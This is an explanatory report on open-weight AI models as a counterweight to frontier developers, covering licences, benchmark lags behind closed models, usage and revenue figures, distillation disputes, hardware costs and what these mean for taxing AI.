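# Open-weight AI models as a counterweight to a few frontier developers, and what they mean for taxing and governing AI

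## What is an open-weight model, and what does releasing one hand over?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Most people use closed models, which stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models this way over the internet, as with ChatGPT or Claude. The few companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day are called frontier developers. Other developers, many of them Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI), publish strong models for download. Some companies do both. OpenAI, for example, sells closed models and has released an open-weight family called gpt-oss.

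CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says one possible benefit of open models is a smaller risk that a few rich companies end up controlling the industry. The number of companies also matters to governments, because an activity is easier to tax and police when it passes through a few sellers.

### Weights, training, inference and tokens

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights through training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, then software measures how far the prediction was from the real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text, and further training shapes how the model answers instructions. Kimi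 K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the programmer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, more than many laptops can store.

Running the finished model is called inference. The program splits the user's text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Every token takes computing power, so sellers usually bill by the token. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A 1,000-token summary of a 10,000-token contract would therefore cost 4.5 cents.

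### Open-weight and open-source

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer has published the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. These are enough to use and alter the model. For instance, a company can fine-tune the weights, which means training them a little further on its own documents.

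An open-source model must meet a stricter standard than an open-weight one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published an Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the data itself, a concession that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, attributed to the practical difficulty of sharing full datasets.

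Even with that concession, hardly any prominent release qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data information the definition requires. Some developers release much more. The American institute Ai2 publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models, and a Swiss public consortium did the same for Apertus, a national model. Both rank near the top of the European Open Source AI Index (2026), which grades models component by component. But they are much smaller than the best-known open-weight releases. The Apertus version in the index has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

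The missing data limits how far open releases can loosen the hold of large developers. As AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out, an organisation without the data and training code cannot trace the model's sources, assess its exposure to copyright claims or reproduce the model. The organisation can keep running the model it has, but it depends on somebody who can afford to train a newer one.

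### What the licences allow

Developers attach a licence to the weights that sets out what people who have the file may do with it. The terms vary a good deal more than the word "open" suggests.

The two most common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. The standard MIT text, which Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) reproduces, gives anyone the right, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the work, provided that the copyright notice stays attached. The developer gives no warranty. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model under MIT, so another company may sell access to it without paying DeepSeek. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, a small model of August 2026 that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends for running on one's own machine. A permissive licence does not make a model open-source. In *Meta’s Bold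 Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) reports this point from Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who says that Meta's licence is a true open-source licence but that Meta released the weights without the training data or code.

Restricted licences let people download the model but exclude certain users or uses. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name. Its K3 licence, however, requires a business that sells others access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A company of any size can use K3 internally without such an agreement. As Willison quotes the terms, the French developer Mistral's licence for its coding model Devstral 2 gives no rights to a company with monthly revenue above $20 million,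 which rules out internal use too.

Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) describes other variants in a comparison of Chinese licences. Alibaba set a $50 million threshold for its flagship Qwen3.8-Max and applied it to coding and office assistants that would compete with its own. It kept a smaller model of the same generation under Apache 2.0. MiniMax barred all commercial use of one model without written permission, then relaxed the rule for its next model two months later. The licence for its video model H3 excludes users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they get separate authorisation.

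Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call K3's revenue threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. But SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of tokens in China, had total revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu. The clause is aimed at the largest companies, since it counts total revenue rather than revenue from K3. A start-up with $19 million in sales, all from serving K3, needs no agreement with Moonshot, while a cloud giant needs one even if it has sold almost no access to K3.

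Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, whatever the licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The developer can keep its next model closed or change the terms on it, and it can sue anyone it finds breaking the licence on this one, but it cannot switch off the copies.

### Four routes for one request

Suppose a small accountancy firm wants a model to summarise a client's contract. The request can take four routes, which differ in who holds the weights, who can read the contract, who earns money and who could end the arrangement.

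| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can see the request | Who receives the money | Who could cut the firm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer's service | The developer, sometimes with a partner | The developer or partner | The developer, sometimes with a partner | The developer or partner |
| Host serving open weights | The host, like anyone else with a copy | The host | The host, which may owe the model's developer a share | The host, though others may offer the same model |
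| Self-hosting in a rented cloud | The firm, on rented machines | The firm; the cloud company controls the machines | The cloud company, for machine time | The cloud company, though the firm can take its copy elsewhere |
| Self-hosting on owned hardware | The firm | The firm | Sellers of hardware and electricity | Nobody at a distance |

If the model is closed, the firm's software sends the contract to the developer's servers and receives the summary back. The developer can raise the price, refuse some kinds of request or withdraw the model. AI Central reports that Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service in 2026, and any application built on them would stop working unless the customer moved it to another model.

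A host is a company that runs a model on its servers and sells the use of it, whether or not it trained the model. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* distinguishes hosts from resellers. A host loads the weights onto its own chips, keeps the model running and pays the cost of each answer. A reseller passes requests to a company that runs the model and earns the difference in price, so the contract may extend to more companies than accountants assume. By Willison's count, seven providers offered K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, and a customer unhappy with one can switch to another.

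The host's freedom is also limited. K3's licence lets Moonshot demand a contract, and Moonshot has been asking for up to 30% of the revenue in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The parties have not yet agreed which usage data Moonshot would receive, according to Wallstreetcn, but that data could let Moonshot regain some view of what customers do. Hosts also impose terms on their customers. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers from using the output of Kimi models on its platform to build competing AI systems.

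Self-hosting means running a downloaded model for one's own use. To do this in a rented cloud, the accountants hire machines by the hour, copy the weights onto them and send the contract there. They pay for machine time whether or not the model is in use, and the cloud company does not need to count tokens. But the company physically controls the computers, so the contract's privacy depends on the company's promises and on technical safeguards such as encryption.

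When a firm runs a model on its own hardware, no outside company handles its requests. The firm buys the machines in advance and pays for electricity. If it breaches the model's licence, the developer can sue but cannot switch the model off. Because larger models need more hardware, the right to run one privately is most useful to those with the equipment or with modest needs. A model like Muse Glimmer can run on a capable personal computer, but K3 needs a server with many specialised chips. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* predicts that most people will use K3 through Moonshot or a licensed host.

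### Four things that can be concentrated

People who worry about concentration in AI often mean different things by it, and an open release can change one of these without affecting the others.

Concentration in frontier models means that few companies can train the best ones. In a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026, closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four, typically about four months behind the leaders. Publishing weights lets many people use a strong model, but it increases the number of companies able to train one only to the extent that rivals learn from the release.

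Releasing a model does not supply the chips and data centres needed to run it. Moonshot itself had so little computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups in the rush after K3's launch, according to Webster and Xu. Companies with spare capacity can therefore gain from a model they did not build.

Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already have the business customers, are about distribution, or how a product reaches its customers. Even when models are free to download, a small share of them get much of the attention. About 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

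Open models have a much smaller share of AI revenue than of AI use. When Mozilla announced the first edition of its report in July 2026, it said that open models accounted for roughly a third of use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same report, gives 20% of use, measured in tokens, and the same 4% of revenue. Revenue is not profit, however, and the low share could mean either that closed developers are collecting most of the gains from AI or that users of open models are keeping the gains themselves by paying less.

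### Three terms from taxation

A tax base is what a government measures to calculate a tax, and a collection point is where it gathers the money. For a petrol tax, the base is the number of litres sold. The collection points are the few refineries and importers that the petrol passes through, because billing them and letting them add the tax to their prices is far simpler than billing every driver.

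Economic rent is profit beyond what a business needs to keep supplying its product. The only filling station on a long desert road can charge well above what it needs to cover fuel, wages and a reasonable return on the pumps. The excess is rent, and a government can in principle tax it away without closing the station, because the owner would keep selling petrol without it. In AI, the main source of rent is a model that others cannot match.

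A tax on AI could be based on tokens, sales, profits or electricity. A closed developer could easily collect a tax on tokens because it already counts them to bill its customers. When a firm runs downloaded weights on its own machines, it produces its own tokens, so there is no seller to collect the tax.

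## How far behind the closed frontier are open models?

By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are two to seven months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap depends on the test used and changes with every major release on either side.

### How to compute a lag

Researchers measure capability lag using a test that many models have taken. The lag is the number of days between an open model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Averaging over many open models or many days gives a general estimate.

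Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with the Progress Index, a scale on which Artificial Analysis compares models from different years. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, and its lag at release was 64 days, the time since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

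The length of the lag depends on which dates are used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, before it published the weights, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If that day counts as the release date, the lag is only 52 days. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days.

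Raschka's figures for how far open models lag the closed frontier at release show no steady decline. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

### Estimates from general tests, long tasks and hacking

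In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better.

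The word "significantly" matters here because the scores have wide error margins. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6, with a range from about 148 to 159. Edwards and Emberson therefore recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, since the closed model may still be somewhat better. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

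Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. Its index therefore gives no sign that open models are catching up.

Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the closed horizon doubles every 5.5 months. In 4.4 months the closed horizon grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model.

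Mozilla's trends also imply that open models are catching up, since their horizon doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. However, Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and an earlier extrapolation of this kind has already failed. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line through the lags on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days using the Progress Index.

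In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how far two Chinese models lag in hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

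AISI also tested the models on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. One network has about 20 machines, and the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The summary makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look better than it is. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. AISI says its results cannot support conclusions about other abilities.

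### Why gaps in points disagree

News reports often give the gap in points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which can change greatly within weeks. This gap compares an open model with the current leader, which may have just raised the top score by a lot. The lag in months is instead measured from the release of the closed model with the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's calculation from 17 June 2026, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was nine points behind the leader.

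Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap. On 1 September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on version 4.1.1 of the index. By late September the gap was about twelve points. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the new open leader. Part of the increase may come from the tests rather than the models, because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with different tests.

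The gap shrank again in October. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on version 4.3.2 of its index, which combines ten tests. That was three points below Opus 5.5 and two above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Willison, no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so well against the frontier before.

Closed developers responded with new models within weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and three more Gemini 4 models between 9 and 18 November. Alibaba, which has published many open models, released its new Qwen4-Max only as a closed service. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 368 to 337 on the Progress Index. That index uses a different scale from the Intelligence Index, so the 31-point lead cannot be compared with October's three-point gap.

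Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. The measured gap disappears if a test is so easy that every current model passes or so hard that they all fail. A gap measured in points is most useful for comparing models on one version of an index on one day.

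### Where open models match closed ones, and where they trail

An overall score hides large differences between kinds of work. In Mozilla's comparison of September 2026, Kimi K3 ranked first in building website interfaces, based on a blind vote by developers. It scored 88.3 on command-line tasks, just behind the 88.8 of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. On real software-engineering problems, the gap was wider, with Kimi K3 scoring 81.2 and Fable 5 scoring 86.6. Mozilla warns that vendors ran most of the tests in the comparison.

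K3 was more clearly behind on professional tasks, where Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points on the GDPval-AA test. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

The gap between open and closed models had changed by the time Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published a benchmark table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The selection below compares K3.1 Pro with the highest score among Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The results come from Moonshot, and the full table includes some of its internal tests.

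| Kind of work and test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA v2.1, Elo) | 1846 | 1866 |
| Hard academic questions (HLE-Full, no tools) | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Scientific command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 38.1 | 68.1 |
| Writing programs (Program Bench) | 31.5 | 65.0 |
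| Exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench) | 74.7 | 100 |

On professional tasks, the gap is down to 20 Elo points, which is nearly even. But K3.1 Pro gets less than half the best closed score on writing programs and only slightly more than half on scientific work. A company choosing a model would learn more from the scores on tasks closest to its own work than from the overall index.

K3.1 Pro places much lower in a ranking based on real use than on the Intelligence Index. Agent Arena, a ranking that IT之家 describes, draws on more than 17,500 long sessions in which people used models for their own tasks. It counts signals such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall, though rank can exaggerate the gap if many closed models perform about equally well.

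Long documents are another weak point, at least for some open models. Mozilla reports a test in which a model must find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 1,500 pages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. The difference matters to an accountancy firm that wants to search a client's whole archive at once, but much less to one that only wants a summary of a single contract.

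Kimi K3 also did worse at hacking than its general scores would suggest. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. They gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

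On the simulated network that AISI had used before, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities. Ordinary customers can do less with the closed models because the safeguards stay on.

### Could the true gap be larger?

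Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, and that a plausible reason is that open models are tuned more heavily to public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

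If that holds, four months on public tests would mean nearly eight months in practice. However, private tests might overstate the gap, according to the post. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly lowers that model's score.

Specialised tests suggest that public-benchmark estimates of the lag need a correction smaller than a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test Epoch made from photographs of furniture assembly. AISI's tests found GLM-5.2 to be four to seven months behind. These lags match or exceed the public-benchmark estimates, but the tests cover narrow skills.

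Developers also keep some of their strongest models from the public for safety or competitive reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to vetted organisations. Epoch and Raschka count only models they can test, so the lags they report understate how far ahead closed developers are internally. This affects who holds the most advanced capability, but it matters less to a customer choosing between a closed service and an open model, because the customer cannot buy an unreleased model.

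The gap in capability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. Suppose that open models stay 4.4 months behind. If the closed time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If progress sped up and the horizon doubled every three months, the factor would be about 2.8.

How much the wider gap matters depends on the work. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks of less than eight hours, and that neither can handle tasks of more than twelve. This overstates what the models can do, because a time horizon is the task length at which a model still fails half the time. Even so, the lag has little effect on work that open models already do well. It matters much more to a company selling the best coding assistant, or to security staff who use the lag to repair software before attackers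 have similar tools.

### Distillation and how much it explains

One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the answers of the model being trained, and train on the grades. Neither method requires the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) discusses where standard industry practice ends.

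On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and says the companies used services that resell access.

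Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

Anthropic also claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it does not estimate how large a part. Its counts of exchanges do not settle the question, because they are a poor guide to a model's strength. DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the exchanges, yet it makes some of the strongest open models. Anthropic did not accuse Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking when AISI published its July study. Z.ai may, however, have distilled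 other models or escaped detection.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to improve K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. That probably left enough time to use Fable's outputs in a late round of training, but hardly enough to build the model with them.

The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain K3's uneven scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training on Claude's answers would give a model few examples of that work and many of programming and general knowledge. K3.1 Pro's scores are evidence against this explanation, or at least against treating the weakness in hacking as permanent. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, more than twice K3's 32.2 three months earlier. The comparison is loose because the two institutes tested K3, while the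 newer figure comes from the vendor's side. But if the gain is real, Moonshot found a way to teach its model skills that it supposedly could not learn from Claude's public answers.

In February, Anthropic said it was strengthening its defences against distillation. If open models were catching up mainly by copying closed ones, effective defences should lengthen the lag. Moonshot's lag has not grown so far in Raschka's figures, which put it at 95 days for K3 in July and 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November, but the defences may not be working.

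## Who uses open models, and on whose computers?

Most developers who add AI to their software use open models, but large American companies mostly use models from three closed developers. Both findings can be true because the first is a count of individual developers, while the second approximates spending. Neither shows whose computers run the open models, and there is no reliable figure for that.

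### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 open language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Most of the data comes from Hugging Face, which counts a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Automated software tests often fetch the same small model repeatedly, which inflates the total. But a bank might download a model once and serve 50,000 employees from its own copy. Cloud companies may also keep copies for their customers, so some of the largest deployments add very few downloads to the count.

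Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot. According to Hugging Face (2026), the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights. Kimi K3 has almost 7,000 times as many.

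Small models lead in downloads partly because developers release so many of them. Among the most popular models of each size, those with 1 to 9 billion weights get only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion. Lambert and Brand also found that other data on use follow the same trends as downloads. Download counts may therefore be a fair guide to which developers are gaining users, but a poor guide to how much work each model does.

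### Requests and tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to companies running the models they choose, so its figures measure actual use. In August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's top ten models by tokens had open weights, according to Mozilla, and seven of those eight came from China. DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had ranked first in weekly requests for 51 weeks. Tokens measure volume better than requests do, because a request can be a one-line question or a whole archive of documents.

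OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. A company with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic does not need a marketplace. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at only 1–2%, without explaining where that figure comes from, and says its traffic leans towards open models. OpenRouter's own ranking from February included a free model in the top ten. The applications using the most tokens included several coding agents, which work through long tasks and process a lot of text.

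The traffic is also cheap. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an investment research note, estimates that OpenRouter handles about 250 trillion tokens a month and keeps roughly 5% of what customers pay. At that fee, annual revenue of $140 million implies $2.8 billion in customer spending, or about 93 cents per million tokens. K3's input tokens cost more than three times as much, and its output tokens cost even more. Sacra attributes this to developers moving their easier tasks to cheaper open models.

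### The developer survey

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* presents a survey the research firm ran with Mozilla in May 2026. It covered 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. In Greater China and the rest of East Asia, 89% used open models.

Many of these developers were still experimenting. Only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in software that people rely on, compared with 63% for closed models. More developers used open models than closed ones, but multiplying each rate by the number of users shows that slightly fewer had an open model in production, about 40% of all the developers compared with about 45% for closed models.

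Among professional developers using closed models, 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises had them in production. For open models, the rate stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes. SlashData concludes that large companies cannot overcome the difficulties simply by spending more, and that open models need better tools for deployment and maintenance. But Mozilla's breakdown of the same survey suggests that cost is still an obstacle. High infrastructure or computing costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%, while 17% complained of poor performance. Large companies may also apply stricter security rules, since 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a problem.

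### Where the 88% comes from

According to a widely repeated estimate, three closed developers hold 88% of the business market. The estimate comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) at the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. In September 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cited Menlo's estimate in warning that a handful of firms could set prices and dictate terms.

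Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025, asking what share of their AI work used each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with published financial figures. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier and 13% in the survey's mid-year edition (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Chinese open models had about 1%.

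Menlo describes these shares as approximate spending, but it inferred them mainly from companies' reports of their use of APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. Menlo's separate estimate of market size leaves out payments to cloud companies and hosts for running models, which are a large part of what an open model costs its users. It is also unclear how fully the shares include models that companies run themselves.

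The people circulating the figure have a stake in it. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it ranks first, and in OpenRouter, and its report marks both with an asterisk. The World Economic Forum article is by Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, a start-up that works on open-weight models and signed an open letter supporting them. The figure supports Menlo's claim that Anthropic is winning and Kostanyan's argument that the market is too concentrated. These interests do not make the figure wrong. Its age is a more serious weakness, because the survey took place eight months before Moonshot released K3.

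A later measure, The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* (2026), also shows concentrated revenue. It covers only AI start-ups, which excludes Google, so it cannot confirm the 88% despite the similar number. But it makes it unlikely that open models had taken much of the revenue by then.

### How the figures fit together

Suppose the accountancy firm from earlier uses three models in one month. It downloads a small open model and processes 50 million tokens on its own computer. It sends 60 million tokens of routine work to a larger open model through OpenRouter, at $1 per million. It sends its hardest work, 40 million tokens, directly to the developer of a closed model, at $10 per million. These quantities and prices are invented to show how each measure would record the same firm.

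| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Downloads | One download of a small model |
| OpenRouter's token ranking | 60 million tokens, all for an open model |
| Developer survey | One user of both open and closed models |
| Spending on model services | $60 for open and $400 for closed, giving open models 13% |

Open models handled 110 million of the firm's 150 million tokens, or 73%. The 50 million tokens processed on the firm's own computer appear only as a single download.

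A similar difference in price could explain much of the gap between use and revenue in the wider market. If open models account for a third of use and 4% of revenue, as Mozilla estimated, they bring in about a twelfth as much revenue per unit of use as closed models. If they account for 20% of use, the Open Source Initiative's figure for tokens, they bring in about a sixth as much.

Some people use open models without choosing them. Tully and colleagues report that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for features its customers see, and that the coding company Cursor built an internal model on Qwen. A traveller asking Airbnb for help would not appear as an open-model user in any of these measures.

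### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page offers the full weights for download in a format that uses about 4 bits per weight. Many developers release a model at 16 bits, and others then round the weights to save space, which can make the model less accurate. Moonshot prepared K3 for low precision late in training, so the 4-bit version is the original model rather than a reduced copy.

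At four bits (half a byte) each, 2.8 trillion weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. The other 160 gigabytes of the 1.56-terabyte download are probably scaling factors that the format stores with the weights, and parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

To run at a useful speed, the model needs to fit into the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Each of K3's expert layers contains 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. K3 therefore calculates with only 104 billion weights per token, less than 4% of the total. This reduces the amount of computing but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts.

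The table compares K3's 1.56 terabytes with the memory of several Nvidia systems. AceCloud, a cloud company, lists the memory of the three single servers, each with eight GPUs.

| System | Total GPU memory | Does K3 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | No |
| One server with 8 B200s | 1.44 TB | No |
| One server with 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | Yes |
| Two servers with 16 H200s | 2.3 TB | Yes |
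| Four servers with 32 H100s | 2.6 TB | Yes |

The B200 server would barely hold the 1.4 terabytes that the simple calculation predicts, but Spheron, which also rents out GPUs, warns that the server cannot load the real files. The B300 server has about 740 gigabytes left over, which it needs for the text the model is processing. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of widely used software for running models, names eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips as the easiest choice.

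Older hardware also works, with more effort. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a successful installation across two servers, and the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for efficient service, according to Hyperstack's technical guide. One server can run K3, but a host with many customers has good reason to use far more.

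### What the hardware costs

A server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs started at $414,755 in Exxact's *TensorEX 8U HGX B300 Server* listing, and Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* estimates a price of $400,000 to $500,000 or more. The buyer also pays for electricity, cooling and staff.

Renting avoids the upfront cost. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* starts at $40,228 a month, so ten months' rent comes close to Exxact's purchase price. Runpod charges about $72 an hour.

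At Moonshot's price, the contract summary from earlier costs 4.5 cents. The accountants would have to summarise 1,600 contracts an hour, day and night, before Runpod's server became cheaper than paying by the token, assuming the server could keep up. If they bought Exxact's server and used it for four years, the purchase price alone would average about $284 a day, enough to buy 6,300 summaries from Moonshot. A firm that summarises 100 contracts a day would pay Moonshot $4.50 a day.

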